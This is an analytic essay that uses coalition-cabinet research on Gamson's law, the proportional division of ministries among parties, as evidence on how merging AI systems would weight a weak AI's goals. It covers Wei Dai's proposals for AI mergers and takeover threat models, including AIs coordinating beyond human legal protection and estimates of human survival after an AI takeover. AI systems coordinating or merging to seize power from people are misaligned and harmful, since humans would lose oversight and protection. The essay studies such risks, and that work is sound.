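# Gamson's law as evidence on how merging AIs would weight a minor party's goals

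## Merging AIs, coalition cabinets and Gamson's hypothesis

Gamson's law is the finding that parties in a coalition government divide its ministries roughly in proportion to the parliamentary seats each brings, with small parties usually getting a little extra. It is named after the sociologist William Gamson, and political scientists have tested it mostly on Western European governments since 1945. It bears on a question from the study of AI risk. If several powerful AI systems merged into one agent with a combined goal, and only a weak one among them cared about humans, how much would that care affect what the merged agent did?

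Nobody has watched AIs merge, so any answer has to come from theory or from cases that resemble a merger. One such case is the coalition cabinet, in which parties of very unequal size pool their votes, agree on a joint program and divide power in shares that are well recorded. Whether a case like this carries over to AIs depends on what determined the shares and whether that cause would also be present among AIs. If a small party gets its ministries because it could bring the government down, then a weak AI would need a comparable threat before it could expect comparable treatment.

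### What it would mean for AIs to merge

The computer engineer Wei Dai set out the idea in a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (2008). He started from two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of these costs but raises agency costs, the costs of getting a firm's managers to serve its owners.

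Dai suggested that AIs could merge without the agency costs. Two AIs would build a third to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and physical assets. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The original AIs would need to check the new one only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than checking what code an existing AI is actually running. If he is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until a single agent remained. Minds that can't build a successor could get the same result by rewriting themselves to share one goal, though Dai noted that this might stall when only two were left, because there would be no third party to referee.

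An AI's weight is the number that multiplies its utility function in the average. Dai's message leaves open how the AIs would agree on the weights. Presumably they would bargain, each considering what it would get if the talks failed, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. An AI that could win a war, or do a lot of damage while losing one, has a better fallback and can hold out for a larger weight.

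Within two months Dai found a problem with his own proposal. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes one AI that wants at least 60 percent of the accessible universe made into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 percent made into staples, each indifferent to any smaller share. A war could ruin both and an even split would satisfy neither, so they have reason to make a deal. But a successor that maximizes the average of the two goals will pursue whichever is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI whose goal is less likely to succeed can foresee this and will refuse to merge. It would accept something close to a coin flip between the goals, but an ordinary expected utility maximizer never has a reason to prefer the coin flip to the better of the two options.

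Different beliefs can also block a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs have different guesses at the combination of a safe, and each is 90 percent confident in its own. Each would pay to try its guess. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess 45 percent and try neither, so both AIs expect to do better without merging. The paperclip case is more worrying for a minor party, the participant with little power, because it shows that a positive weight in the combined goal can be worth nothing.

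Dai returned to merging in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, and drew two consequences, both bad for humans. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live among far more capable robots much as retirees live in a foreign country, provided the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. AIs that can merge don't need laws among themselves, so humans would lose that protection and have to rely on whatever weight their welfare has in the merged goal. The second consequence is that a corrigible AI, one that lets a human shut it down or change how it works, seemingly could not merge with an AI that isn't corrigible or is corrigible in a different way. An AI designed to defer to people might then be left out of the merger altogether, which could easily be worse for humans than having it as the smallest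 member.

### Whether AIs have goals to average

Two AIs can take a weighted average of their goals only if each has a function that scores outcomes, and it's far from clear that AIs do. Today's systems are neural networks, and nobody writes their goals in. Whatever goals they have lie somewhere among billions of numerical parameters, and one AI may be no better at reading another's than a person is at reading a colleague's brain scan. If each network has a part that scores outcomes, AIs might be able to merge without a written formula, by isolating those parts and optimizing an average of the scores. AIs with cleanly separable goals might then outcompete the rest because they could merge.

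Evidence on whether current language models have coherent utility functions is mixed. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a utility function, and that the fit improved as models grew. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 statements from that earlier work, had another model write six variants of each with more or less of whatever made it desirable, and asked models to choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 did so across all seven versions in 41.3 percent of the tests, and in 58.6 percent when it reasoned before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 percent. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, but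 the results don't look like choices that fit a utility function more closely as models grow.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found orderly preferences in seven models. Their fitted rankings correctly predicted about 94 percent of the choices held out of the fitting. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges (also language models) preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers instead compared prompts with and without a plain exhortation to do well, the work done with the exhortation won 76.8 percent of the time. The models could evidently do better work when exhorted to, but their own stated preferences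 didn't lead them to do it.

Neither result rules out mergers later on. Dai's argument concerns agents that pursue their goals hard enough to fight over them, and an AI without stable goals could hardly be a party to a merger anyway. Dai also pointed out in a sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), that AIs could coordinate easily without explicit utility functions, because many copies of one AI, all serving the same person, could run a large part of an economy. But copies with a single aim have no weights to settle, so this route avoids the bargaining problem without solving it. For now it seems best to treat "weight" as an idealized number for how strongly a successor would act on one of the goals it inherited.

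### Two ways for a goal to be minor

Concern for humans could enter a merger in two ways. A weak AI might care a great deal about humans while its stronger partners don't care at all. It has little computing power and few factories, but it takes part in the talks and can say no, like a small party in coalition negotiations. Alternatively, the strong AIs might each be willing to spend a small amount of their resources on human survival or welfare, though no AI in the talks is devoted to humans. The nearest thing in politics is a faction or a strand of opinion inside a large party. No negotiator has this preference as a main demand, and perhaps none needs to. If each AI gives human survival a hundredth of the weight in its goal, then any weighted average of the goals does too, as long as someone writes it into the successor.

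A slight preference for keeping humans alive might be enough to save them, because doing so may take very few resources. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that it would slow the AIs' industrial expansion by probably less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He guesses there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs that had seized power would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and roughly a 20 percent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, never get around to so small a priority, or be in an industrial race that they can't coordinate to stop. A merger would end the race, so in that respect humans might do better under merged AIs than under competing ones. Greenblatt notes that none of this helps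 people whom the AIs kill while taking over.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea of a small share set aside for humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI with some humanlike values differs from an AI with full human values at a low weighting. The AI's other preferences would distort its small preference about humans. An AI that liked having humans around would probably want to edit them first. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" can be read in many ways. In one of their examples, the AI grants every wish within some energy budget until somebody wishes for the end of humanity.

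This is a serious objection, and evidence about cabinets can't answer it. A green party's ministers know more or less what their party wants. Evidence about shares is relevant to what happens to a preference for the right thing once some participant has it, but not to how likely AIs are to have one. Greenblatt's argument also requires an AI that will actually give up resources for humans. An AI could prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still choose a few more computers over the humans when it can't have both.

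### How a coalition cabinet forms

In a parliamentary system, voters elect a parliament, and a majority in parliament can dismiss the government with a vote of no confidence. When no party wins a majority, several parties often agree to govern together. The head of state normally invites the leader of the largest party to try first to form a government. The party given this task is called the formateur, and it usually gets the post of prime minister. The negotiators agree on a joint program and decide which party will run each ministry, which political scientists call a portfolio. Portfolios matter because a minister controls staff, money and the drafting of laws in one area. They are also easy to count, which makes them useful to researchers.

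Suppose a parliament has 150 seats, so a majority is 76. Party A, with 60 seats, and party B, with 20, form a government. A party's seat share is its seats divided by all the seats the governing parties hold, so A's is 75 percent and B's is 25 percent. If they divide 16 ministries in strict proportion, A gets 12 and B gets four. If B gets five instead, its portfolio share is about 31 percent and its small-party bonus is about 6 percentage points.

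We could also judge what B deserves by its bargaining power. The coalition would lose its majority if either A or B left, so both parties are pivotal. If neither has another possible partner, they have equal bargaining power, and B could hold out for eight ministries instead of four. A weak AI whose consent the others needed would be in B's position. If the merging AIs set weights by bargaining power instead of contribution, its goal might get half the weight rather than a small share.

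### What Gamson proposed

In *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961), Gamson hypothesized that any participant will expect the others to demand a share of the payoff "proportional to the amount of resources which they contribute". The hypothesis doesn't cover the shares that participants actually receive. Gamson needed it to predict who would join with whom. Someone who expects everyone to demand a proportional share does best in the smallest coalition that can still win, because his own contribution is the largest fraction of the total there.

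Browne and Franklin (1973), in *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies*, turned the hypothesis into a claim about results. They took postwar cabinets in thirteen countries, measured a party's resources as the seats it contributed and its payoff as the percentage of ministries it received, and found that the two matched closely, apart from some overpayment of small parties and underpayment of large ones. A note in the article admits that they had altered Gamson's proposition by requiring a one-to-one ratio, which they thought he had obviously intended. (When partners divide the whole payoff the ratio can hardly be anything else, since both sets of shares add up to 100 percent.)

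The choice to measure contributions in seats matters when applying the finding elsewhere, because parties also contribute other things, such as a popular leader or a reputation that reassures foreign lenders. A study that counts only seats can show that ministries track seats, but not that a party's partners gave it ministries because of its seats.

They also excluded two parties that had supported a government during a crisis and taken no ministries, reasoning that bargaining hadn't produced that result. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the law describes parties that joined and took office. An AI that went along with a merger and got no weight for its goal would correspond to the cases they left out.

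The theory that Gamson built on his hypothesis predicted coalitions poorly. Browne had tested it on the same thirteen democracies, and it had about a 2% chance of identifying the coalition that actually formed. The proportional split of ministries has therefore held up better than the theory behind it, and its cause is still disputed.

### The analogy, row by row

To use coalition cabinets as evidence about merging AIs, we have to match the parts of one to the parts of the other. Each row of the table is a conjectured match, and the last column lists what the evidence would have to settle.

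| Coalition cabinet | Merger of AIs | To test |
|---|---|---|
| Seats a party brings | Power an AI brings | Can AIs agree on how much power each one has? |
| Ministries a party receives | Weight of an AI's goal | Does a weight secure anything, as a ministry does? |
| Government policy | What the merged AI does | Do larger shares lead to better results for the goal? |
| Leaving the cabinet | Refusing the merger | Does the threat work if it is available only once? |

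The top row may not hold for merging AIs. Election officials count seats, everyone accepts the count, and each seat is worth one vote whoever holds it. An AI's power is a mixture of computing, industry, weapons and secrets, and an AI with a hidden military advantage might lose that advantage by proving it exists. Without an agreed measure of power, the AIs have no obvious basis for weighting their goals proportionally.

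Matching ministries to weights is harder still. A minister from a small party runs a department and can usually do some things there that the larger partner wouldn't have chosen. A weight gives the minor goal no such control, because the merged AI uses the whole combined goal to make every decision. If the next unit of resources is always better spent on the dominant goal, the minor goal gets nothing, as the less promising of Dai's two AIs would have. A merger that gave each goal its own stock of matter and energy would be closer to a cabinet, but Dai's proposal doesn't work that way. Even in politics, a ministry doesn't guarantee policy, since a party can hold the environment ministry and still have the finance ministry refuse to fund its plans.

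The last row concerns timing. A coalition partner can leave at any time while the government lasts, so the larger party has to consider that threat even after ministers take office. In Dai's merger, the AIs check the successor once and then hand over everything at the start. The weak AI has nothing left to withdraw after that, so it must use any leverage it has before the handover. If small parties get their ministries mainly because they can leave later, then governments in which parliament can't dismiss the leader, such as presidential ones, should resemble merging AIs more closely than the Western European cabinets where researchers first found the law.

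## Western European cabinets since 1945: how close to proportional

Browne and Franklin's *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies* covered 324 cases from postwar cabinets, each of them one party in one coalition. The parties' shares of their coalition's seats ranged from 1 to 99 percent. The correlation between seat share and portfolio share was 0.926, where 1 would mean that the cases lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Browne and Franklin also recommended checking whether the relationship is obvious from the scatter plot, which they called the "interocular trauma test".

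A correlation this high still leaves room for a large small-party bonus. If every party received half its seat share plus 20 percentage points, the correlation would be a perfect 1, yet a party with 10 percent of the seats would hold 25 percent of the ministries. To measure the bonus we need the line itself. Browne and Franklin fitted one that predicts seats from ministries:

seat share = −0.01 + 1.07 × portfolio share

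On this line the smallest parties brought about 1 point less of the seats than they received of the ministries, and the largest brought about 6 points more. The small parties' bonus looks very small largely because the line predicts seats from ministries. When points scatter, the line that predicts ministries from seats is a different one, and the two slopes multiply to the square of the correlation. Browne and Franklin's numbers therefore imply that an extra percentage point of seats came with about 0.80 points of ministries, which is almost exactly what later researchers found.

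Small parties' bonus was largest in governments with few parties and tended to reverse in those with many. In three-party coalitions, a party with nearly all the coalition's seats could lose up to a fifth of the ministries that proportionality would have given it, or five in a cabinet of 25. Most large parties lost less. Radical and liberal parties did best of the ideological families, since many of them were small partners in coalitions with few parties. On average their portfolio share exceeded their seat share by five percentage points, which Browne and Franklin described as a return for "nothing more than their presence as coalition partners". A weak AI that merged with one or two strong ones would be in a similar position, and would have more reason to expect a bonus than a weak AI that merged with dozens of others.

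### How much small parties gain

Paul Warwick and James Druckman (2006), in *The Portfolio Allocation Paradox*, fitted the line in the more useful direction, to 807 parties in 268 governments:

portfolio share = 0.069 + 0.793 × seat share

The first number, the intercept, is the predicted share of ministries for a party with no seats. The second, the slope, is how much each additional percentage point of seats adds to that share. A party with 10 percent of the seats can expect 14.8 percent of the ministries, and a party with 60 percent can expect 54.5 percent. In a cabinet of 20, the smaller party would get about three ministries, compared with two under strict proportionality.

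A simple count weights the finance ministry and the ministry of sport equally. If large parties kept the important posts and compensated small ones with extra minor posts, the bonus might not be real. Warwick and Druckman therefore weighted each ministry by its salience, or importance as rated by experts. The intercept fell to 0.052 and the slope rose to 0.843. On this measure, a party with 10 percent of the seats gets 13.6 percent of the cabinet's total value, so its bonus shrinks from 4.8 points to 3.6. Large parties did get better ministries, but that accounts for only about a quarter of the bonus.

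Merging AIs would face a harder version of the same measurement problem. Experts can at least compare the importance of the foreign and fisheries ministries, but utility functions have no built-in common scale. Multiplying one by ten doesn't change the preferences it describes, so a weight of 10 percent means nothing until the AIs agree on a scale.

On both of Warwick and Druckman's lines, parties with less than about a third of the seats get more than a proportional share of ministries, and larger parties get less. This threshold comes from arithmetic, not politics. Governments averaged three parties, so the average party had a third of the seats and a third of the ministries, and a line fitted in this way always passes through the averages. In a two-party government, whatever one partner gains the other loses, so the threshold has to be one half, which a single line for all governments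 can't reproduce.

### Shares that have to add up

In the example government from the previous section, party A has 60 seats, party B has 20 and they divide 16 ministries. Warwick and Druckman's line predicts 66.4 percent of the ministries for A and 26.7 percent for B. Those add up to 93.1 percent, which leaves about one ministry unassigned. With four parties of any size, the predictions add up to 107 percent.

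Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, examined this problem with data on 910 parties in 308 governments from 16 parliamentary democracies. Their ordinary regression produced nearly the same line as Warwick and Druckman's, with an intercept of 0.068 and a slope of 0.790. Its predicted shares added up to less than 95 percent in 46 percent of the governments and to more than 105 percent in another 31 percent.

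Parties' shares of a cabinet lie between 0 and 100% and must add up to 100%, whereas ordinary regression assumes that each party is a separate observation whose share could be any number. If two parties divide 16 ministries and one gets 11, the other must get five, so including the second party as another observation adds no information and makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Researchers had usually dealt with this by dropping one party at random from each government, but in a three-party government the remaining two still compete for the same ministries.

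The limits at 0 and 100 percent cause a different error. A straight line predicts the same gain from an extra percentage point of seats for every party, although one point increases the seat share of a party with 2 percent by half and barely changes that of a party with 60. The line here also predicts that a party with no seats would get nearly 7 percent of the ministries. Martin and Vanberg note that rescaling the predictions to add up to 100 percent doesn't solve the problem, because the correction differs from one government to the next and the published slope then no longer describes what the model predicts.

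### Comparing ratios

Their alternative is to compare ratios between parties. In a two-party government, we divide B's seats by A's and B's ministries by A's, then ask how the second ratio depends on the first. The model fits a straight line to the logarithms of these ratios. A share must lie between 0 and 100 percent, but the logarithm of a ratio can be any number, so the line can't predict an impossible share. When we convert the predictions back into shares, they always add up to 100 percent.

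With three or more parties there are several ratios to choose from. An older version of the method divides every party's share by that of one reference party. This works for elections in which one party, such as the British Conservatives, stands in every district, but no party belongs to every coalition government. Martin and Vanberg instead used the isometric log-ratio transformation, borrowed from geomathematics. They compare the smallest party's share with the geometric mean of all the larger parties' shares (for two numbers, the square root of their product), then compare the next smallest with those larger than it, and so on. Each government gives one fewer comparison than it has parties, and all the comparisons can go into a single regression.

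The line that Martin and Vanberg fitted to these comparisons is

log of portfolio ratio = −0.001 + 0.712 × log of seat ratio

The intercept is practically zero, so a party the same size as its partners gets as many ministries as they do. Exact proportionality would give a slope of 1. The slope is lower than that, so a party smaller than its partners gets more than its proportional share, and the effect grows as the gap in size widens.

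Their worked example is a party one-third the size of its larger partners. The natural logarithm of one-third is about −1.10. Multiplying by 0.71 gives −0.78, and converting back from logarithms gives 0.46. So a party with a third as many seats as its partners gets 46 percent as many ministries. Party B is in this position, with 20 seats to A's 60. It would get 31.4 percent of the portfolios, or about five of 16 ministries, while strict proportionality would give it four.

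If the intercept is zero and one slope applies throughout, raising each party's seat share to the power 0.71 and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent gives the model's predicted ministry shares for a government of any size. Parties with 60, 30 and 10 percent of the seats would get 52.9, 32.3 and 14.8 percent of the ministries.

Martin and Vanberg summarize the average relationship as roughly 4:3, meaning that a party whose seats rise by 4 percent can expect about 3 percent more ministries. Ordinary regression had suggested 5:4. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because 4:3 relates proportional changes and 5:4 relates percentage points, and Martin and Vanberg describe their conversion between the two as an approximation. Still, any slope below 1 implies that small parties do better than exact proportionality, so that finding doesn't depend on the conversion.

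### Is the new estimate better?

To test the two methods, Martin and Vanberg simulated three-party governments with a known true slope, equivalent to 0.74. They generated 500 samples of 300 governments at each of ten levels of inequality between the partners. The log-ratio method recovered the true slope at every level. Ordinary regression estimated a slope somewhat too low when the partners were nearly equal and too high when one dominated. When one party held about 80 percent of the ministries or more, the regression estimate was around 0.87, and its 95 percent confidence intervals almost never contained the true value.

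The simulated governments were built to follow the log-ratio model, so the log-ratio method was expected to succeed on them. The simulation shows how far wrong ordinary regression goes if real cabinets follow that model too. The evidence that they do comes from the fit to real governments, where the old regression line's total squared error is 56 percent larger than the log-ratio model's. Some of that advantage may arise because the log-ratio model can give each government its own slope. But the old line also predicts too many ministries at the bottom of the range and too few at the top, as we would expect if the true relationship were curved.

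The differences between governments may matter more for a weak AI than the change in the average. In 2020, Martin and Vanberg had used ordinary regression and concluded that the effect of seats was about the same everywhere. With the log-ratio method, 148 of the 308 governments had slopes significantly below the old estimate and 17 significantly above it. Slopes varied within countries as well as between them, which suggests to the authors that the circumstances of each negotiation matter more than a country's lasting institutions. Martin described Gamson's law as a tendency rather than a law in Bocconi University's *A Bocconi study challenges the “law” governing the distribution of power*.

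The slopes have an estimated variance of 0.017, so if they follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of governments have a slope between 0.45 and 0.97. Party B would get six of the 16 ministries at the lower end of that range and four at the upper end. Its bonus could be anywhere from almost nothing to two ministries, and B couldn't predict it from its number of seats. AIs would presumably merge only once, so a weak one couldn't rely on doing well on average.

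### Ministries come whole

Part of the small-party bonus exists because parties can only receive whole ministries. In a cabinet of 20, any party that gets a ministry gets at least 5 percent of the posts. A party that contributes 1 percent of the coalition's seats and gets one ministry has five times its proportional share, even if its partners gave it as little as they could.

In a cabinet of 20, strict proportionality would give a party with 8 percent of the seats 1.6 ministries, so it may end up with one or two. A party with 1 percent would be due a fifth of a ministry, so it gets either one or none. Cutler, de Marchi and colleagues point out in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems* that researchers normally delete parties without ministries, so the tiny parties left in the data are the ones whose partners rounded up. Their average share is therefore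 bound to look generous.

This can't be the whole explanation. A party with 10 percent of the seats would be due exactly two of 20 ministries without rounding, yet both the old line and the new model predict about three. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Gamson's Law* (Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason 2013) reports that Indridason tested the idea in earlier work and found that neither the need to hand out whole ministries nor a party's insistence on a minimum number could explain the bonus by itself. The bonus also appeared in every country sampled, so a few unusual countries can't explain it either.

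Any part of small parties' bonus that arises because ministries can't be split would disappear if the merging AIs combined their goals by weight, since their successor could give a goal any weight, even one in a million. Rounding would return if the AIs instead divided up planets or star systems and ran each one according to a single goal. With so many units, the smallest possible share would be tiny, although a single planet might be all that humans needed.

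AIs would also have a reason to refuse any rule that favors participants just for being small. Suppose a party with 10 percent of the seats governs with one large partner. At the average slope, it gets 17.4 percent of the ministries. If it first split into two parties with 5 percent each, they would together get 20.4 percent. A party that split might lose many of its voters, but an AI could copy its software and divide its hardware between the copies. The stronger AIs would foresee this, so they would probably insist on either strict proportionality or some proof that a small participant was really separate.

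### Why parties would settle on seats

None of these regressions explains why seats matter so much. One answer is that proportionality is a focal point, a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. In the economist Thomas Schelling's example, strangers who have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place go to the information desk at Grand Central Station at noon. Party leaders can see that earlier coalition partners divided ministries by seats. If they propose the same division, they can finish the talks sooner and with less risk of ending up outside the government.

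The comparison with Schelling's strangers is imperfect, because the strangers don't care where they meet, while each party would like more ministries. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason argue that a focal point can still work if parties care more about getting into government soon than about winning one more post. They therefore predicted that parties would rely on proportionality most when a negotiation is complex and they are unsure what the others would accept. When the negotiation is simple and the parties know each other's alternatives, a party with an advantage can see how much it can safely demand. Data from 14 Western European countries between 1945 and 1999 fitted this pattern.

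Cutler and colleagues propose a related reason, that parties divide the ministries after the much harder bargaining over policy and are glad to have a simple rule by then. Gary Cox's *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law* (2021) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on convention. In his model, nobody has a built-in advantage in the negotiations, and everyone whose departure would end the coalition's majority must take part, including groups inside parties. The model predicts nearly proportional shares, with a bonus for small parties. In Warwick and Druckman's data, however, differences in bargaining power between whole parties changed the shares only slightly.

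If convention is the main cause of proportionality, the pattern would carry over badly to AIs, because they would have no past mergers to look back on and no official count of power to divide by. They might also be better informed than party leaders. If they could inspect one another's resources and plans, they would be in something like the simple situation, in which the stronger side knows what it can demand and doesn't need a rule of thumb. By Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason's reasoning, this would push the weights away from proportionality and toward whatever the disagreement points implied. AIs that couldn't verify much about each other would have more use for a focal point, but would first have to find one.

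### The same fourteen countries

Three studies over more than 50 years found slopes of about 0.80, 0.793 and 0.790 for the same kind of line, but they are far from independent. In *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?*, Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025) trace how researchers began with a dozen Western European countries plus Israel, later added two more European ones, and then kept testing new theories on largely the same 14 countries. Much of the agreement therefore comes from analyzing the same governments again.

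Bormann and colleagues compared 344 coalition cabinets from the 14 countries usually studied with 476 from 57 other democracies without a presidential system, 285 from Europe between the world wars and 111 from Indian states. In all of them, parliament could dismiss the government. In the usual 14 countries, the prime minister's party, which is usually the largest, got fewer ministries than its seats would predict, or about as many as predicted when parties were compared only within the same country or cabinet. In each of the other three samples, it got more than predicted.

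The 14 countries showed the advantage before the Second World War, so the postwar pattern can't simply reflect something permanent about them. Just adding postwar cabinets from Greece, the United Kingdom and the French Fourth Republic made the disadvantage disappear. Bormann and colleagues leave open why postwar Western Europe is different.

Small parties in the rest of the world may still get a bonus, since the test separates the effect of leading the government from the effect of size. But any extra ministries for the leading party have to come from its partners. The small-party bonus is best established in the one group of countries where the leading party has done unusually badly. A strong AI that organized a merger might resemble the prime ministers' parties in the larger and more varied samples, in which case the weak AI would have to give up part of its share.

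### A party with almost no seats

Cabinet data are most informative about parties with roughly 5 to 60 percent of a coalition's seats, but a weak AI might have far less than 1 percent of the total power. The table shows the two models' predictions as the smaller party in a two-party government shrinks. The old line is Warwick and Druckman's unweighted line, and the log-ratio model uses the average slope of 0.71.

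| Smaller party's seat share | Portfolio share, old line | Portfolio share, log-ratio model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 26.7 percent | 31.4 percent |
| 10 percent | 14.8 percent | 17.4 percent |
| 5 percent | 10.9 percent | 11.0 percent |
| 1 percent | 7.7 percent | 3.7 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 7.0 percent | 0.7 percent |
| One in a million | 6.9 percent | 0.0055 percent |

The log-ratio model predicts more ministries for a small party than the old line does when the party holds more than about 5 percent of the seats, and fewer when it holds less. The gap widens quickly as the party's share shrinks. For a party with a millionth of the seats, the old line predicts 6.9 percent of the ministries, only because the line has to meet the axis somewhere. The log-ratio model predicts about one part in 18,000, which is still 55 times the proportional share but less than a thousandth of the old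 line's figure.

The log-ratio prediction is the more believable of the two because it goes to zero as the party's seat share does, but that doesn't make it reliable. The smallest parties in Browne and Franklin's data had 1 percent of the seats, and a cabinet of 20 or 30 ministers is too small to show what share a much smaller party would receive if shares were divisible. The data don't test whether the same slope holds from 1 percent down to a millionth of the seats, a further factor of 10,000. Even if it does, the slope varies too much between governments for the average to be a useful guide. With slopes between 0.45 and 0.97, a party with a millionth of the seats could expect between 0.00015 and 0.2 percent of the ministries.

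These differences might hardly matter for human survival, since every figure in the table is far larger than the billionth of resources that Greenblatt considered more than enough to keep people alive. If the AIs set aside a share of resources for each goal, strict proportionality would be enough even for a participant with a millionth of the power. The danger is a share of exactly zero, which neither model can predict. The log-ratio method can't include a party that gets no ministries, because zero has no logarithm, and it predicts a positive share for every party with any seats. The old line predicts at least 6.9 percent for everyone. Both models describe how parties divided the ministries once each was sure to get something, so we can't use the cabinet data to determine how much weight a very weak party would have, or whether it would have any.

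## Small parties that a majority depends on: seats against bargaining power

Suppose parties A, B and C hold 45, 45 and 10 of the 100 seats in a parliament. No party has a majority, but any two of them do. C has less than a quarter of A's seats, but B could form a majority with either one. In a government of A and C, dividing the ministries in proportion to seats would give C 18 percent of them, while dividing them by bargaining power would give it half.

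Cabinet data should settle which prediction is closer, but political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about what the data show. C's position is also about the best a weak AI could hope for. If two strong AIs were evenly matched and a third, weaker AI could decide which of them prevailed, its support might be worth far more than its share of the computing power.

### Turning seats into power

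To compute the Shapley-Shubik index, we let the parties join a coalition one at a time and note which one turns it into a majority. Three parties can join in six orders. In this parliament the second to join always completes the majority, and each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one-third.

For the Banzhaf index, we list every coalition that has a majority and count the members whose departure would end that majority. A with B, A with C, and B with C each need both members, while all three together could lose any one and still have a majority. Each party is therefore indispensable in two of the six cases, so each again has one-third of the power. Minimum integer weights are the smallest whole numbers that can replace the seats without changing which coalitions win. Here they are 1, 1 and 1, with a total of 2 needed for a majority.

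The measures sometimes give different results. If one party has 40 seats and three others have 20 each, the minimum integer weights are 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the largest party has two-fifths of the total weight but half the power on both indices. All three measures can also change abruptly. If A took six seats from B, it would have a majority on its own, and C's power would fall from a third to zero even though it kept its 10 seats.

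No rule defines a majority among AIs. The nearest equivalent is any combination of them that could defeat or outbuild the rest. A weak AI would have C's leverage only while the strong ones were closely matched. Its position would be more secure if every AI's consent were necessary, for example because each could wreck resources that the others wanted. All three measures would then give every AI the same power, even the weakest.

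### The case for voting weight

*Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues, working paper 2003, journal article 2005) argued that earlier researchers were wrong to measure seats, because bargaining models are about voting weight and seats are a poor substitute for it. The researchers computed voting weight as minimum integer weights. Some parties in their data had about 10 percent of the seats but no voting weight, because no coalition ever needed them.

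Their argument treats votes as goods with a price. Suppose two parties each have a voting weight of 1 and another has 2. A formateur that needs two more votes can get them from the pair or from the single party, so competition should make the single party cost exactly as much as the pair. Each partner then gets the same price per unit of weight:

partner's share of ministries = price × partner's voting weight ÷ total voting weight in parliament

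The formateur, the party that forms the government, gives each partner a share of the ministries equal to the partner's share of bargaining power times a multiplier. It keeps the rest, and parties outside the government get nothing. If the multiplier is about 2, the formateur has no advantage over its partners. In the best-known model of bargaining by proposals, which David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, the multiplier is 1. A formateur in the 45/45/10 parliament would then give its partner a third of the ministries and keep two-thirds.

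Ansolabehere and colleagues tested this on 240 parliaments in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001. In the 36 that had the same three-way balance of power, the formateur got 63 percent of the ministries on average, which is close to two-thirds and well above half. Across all the parliaments the fitted line was

portfolio share = 0.07 + 1.12 × share of parliament's voting weight + 0.15 if the party is the formateur

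The average government had 15 posts, so leading the negotiations was worth about two extra ministries. If A forms a government with C, this line gives C 44 percent of the ministries.

Other results in the same paper make that figure hard to believe. In the average three-party parliament, the largest party had 44 percent of the seats, the next had 39 and the smallest had 12. The largest party would therefore hold about 53 percent of the coalition's seats if it governed with the second party, and about 79 percent if it governed with the smallest. If these coalitions divided ministries in proportion to seats, a mixture of them could easily give formateurs an average of 63 percent. That average rules out the equal split that Ansolabehere and colleagues compared it with, but not a split by seats.

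Seats also predicted ministries better than voting weights did. The regression on voting weight and formateur status explained 72 percent of the variation in portfolio shares. Replacing voting weight with the usual seat share raised that to 87 percent and cut the formateur's bonus from 15 percentage points to one. Ansolabehere and colleagues regarded the regression on seats as a mistake, because in bargaining theory seats don't matter once we know the voting weights. But the voting-weight regression matched the theory's predictions only loosely. The constant should have been zero but was 0.07, and the other two coefficients implied different values for a partner's vote, 1.12 and about 1.55.

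### Seats and voting weight in one regression

Warwick and Druckman replied in *The Portfolio Allocation Paradox* by putting both measures into the same model. For a given voting weight, a party with 10 more points of seat share can expect about 7 more points of the payoff (a coefficient of 0.705). For a given seat share, 10 more points of voting weight add less than 3 (a coefficient of 0.264). If we count both as shares of the government's total, C's seats are worth about 13 points to it and its voting weight another 13, so it would get roughly 26 percent, much closer to its 18 percent of the seats than to half.

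They looked separately at governments in which all the partners had equal voting weights. The parties with more seats still got a larger share of the payoff, although bargaining models predict that such partners will divide it equally.

Warwick and Druckman found that formateurs, the parties that lead the talks, brought 58.5 percent of their government's seats on average and received 55.3 percent of the payoff, with ministries weighted by salience. Bargaining models predict an advantage for the formateur instead. The two camps disagree mainly because one compares the payoff with seats and the other with voting weight. Large parties tend to have a larger share of seats than of voting weight, and they usually lead the talks. The largest party formed the government in 72 percent of the three-party parliaments, and the smallest did so in one of 36. If ministries are allocated in proportion to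 seats, a regression that controls only for voting weight will make the large party's extra ministries look like an effect of being formateur.

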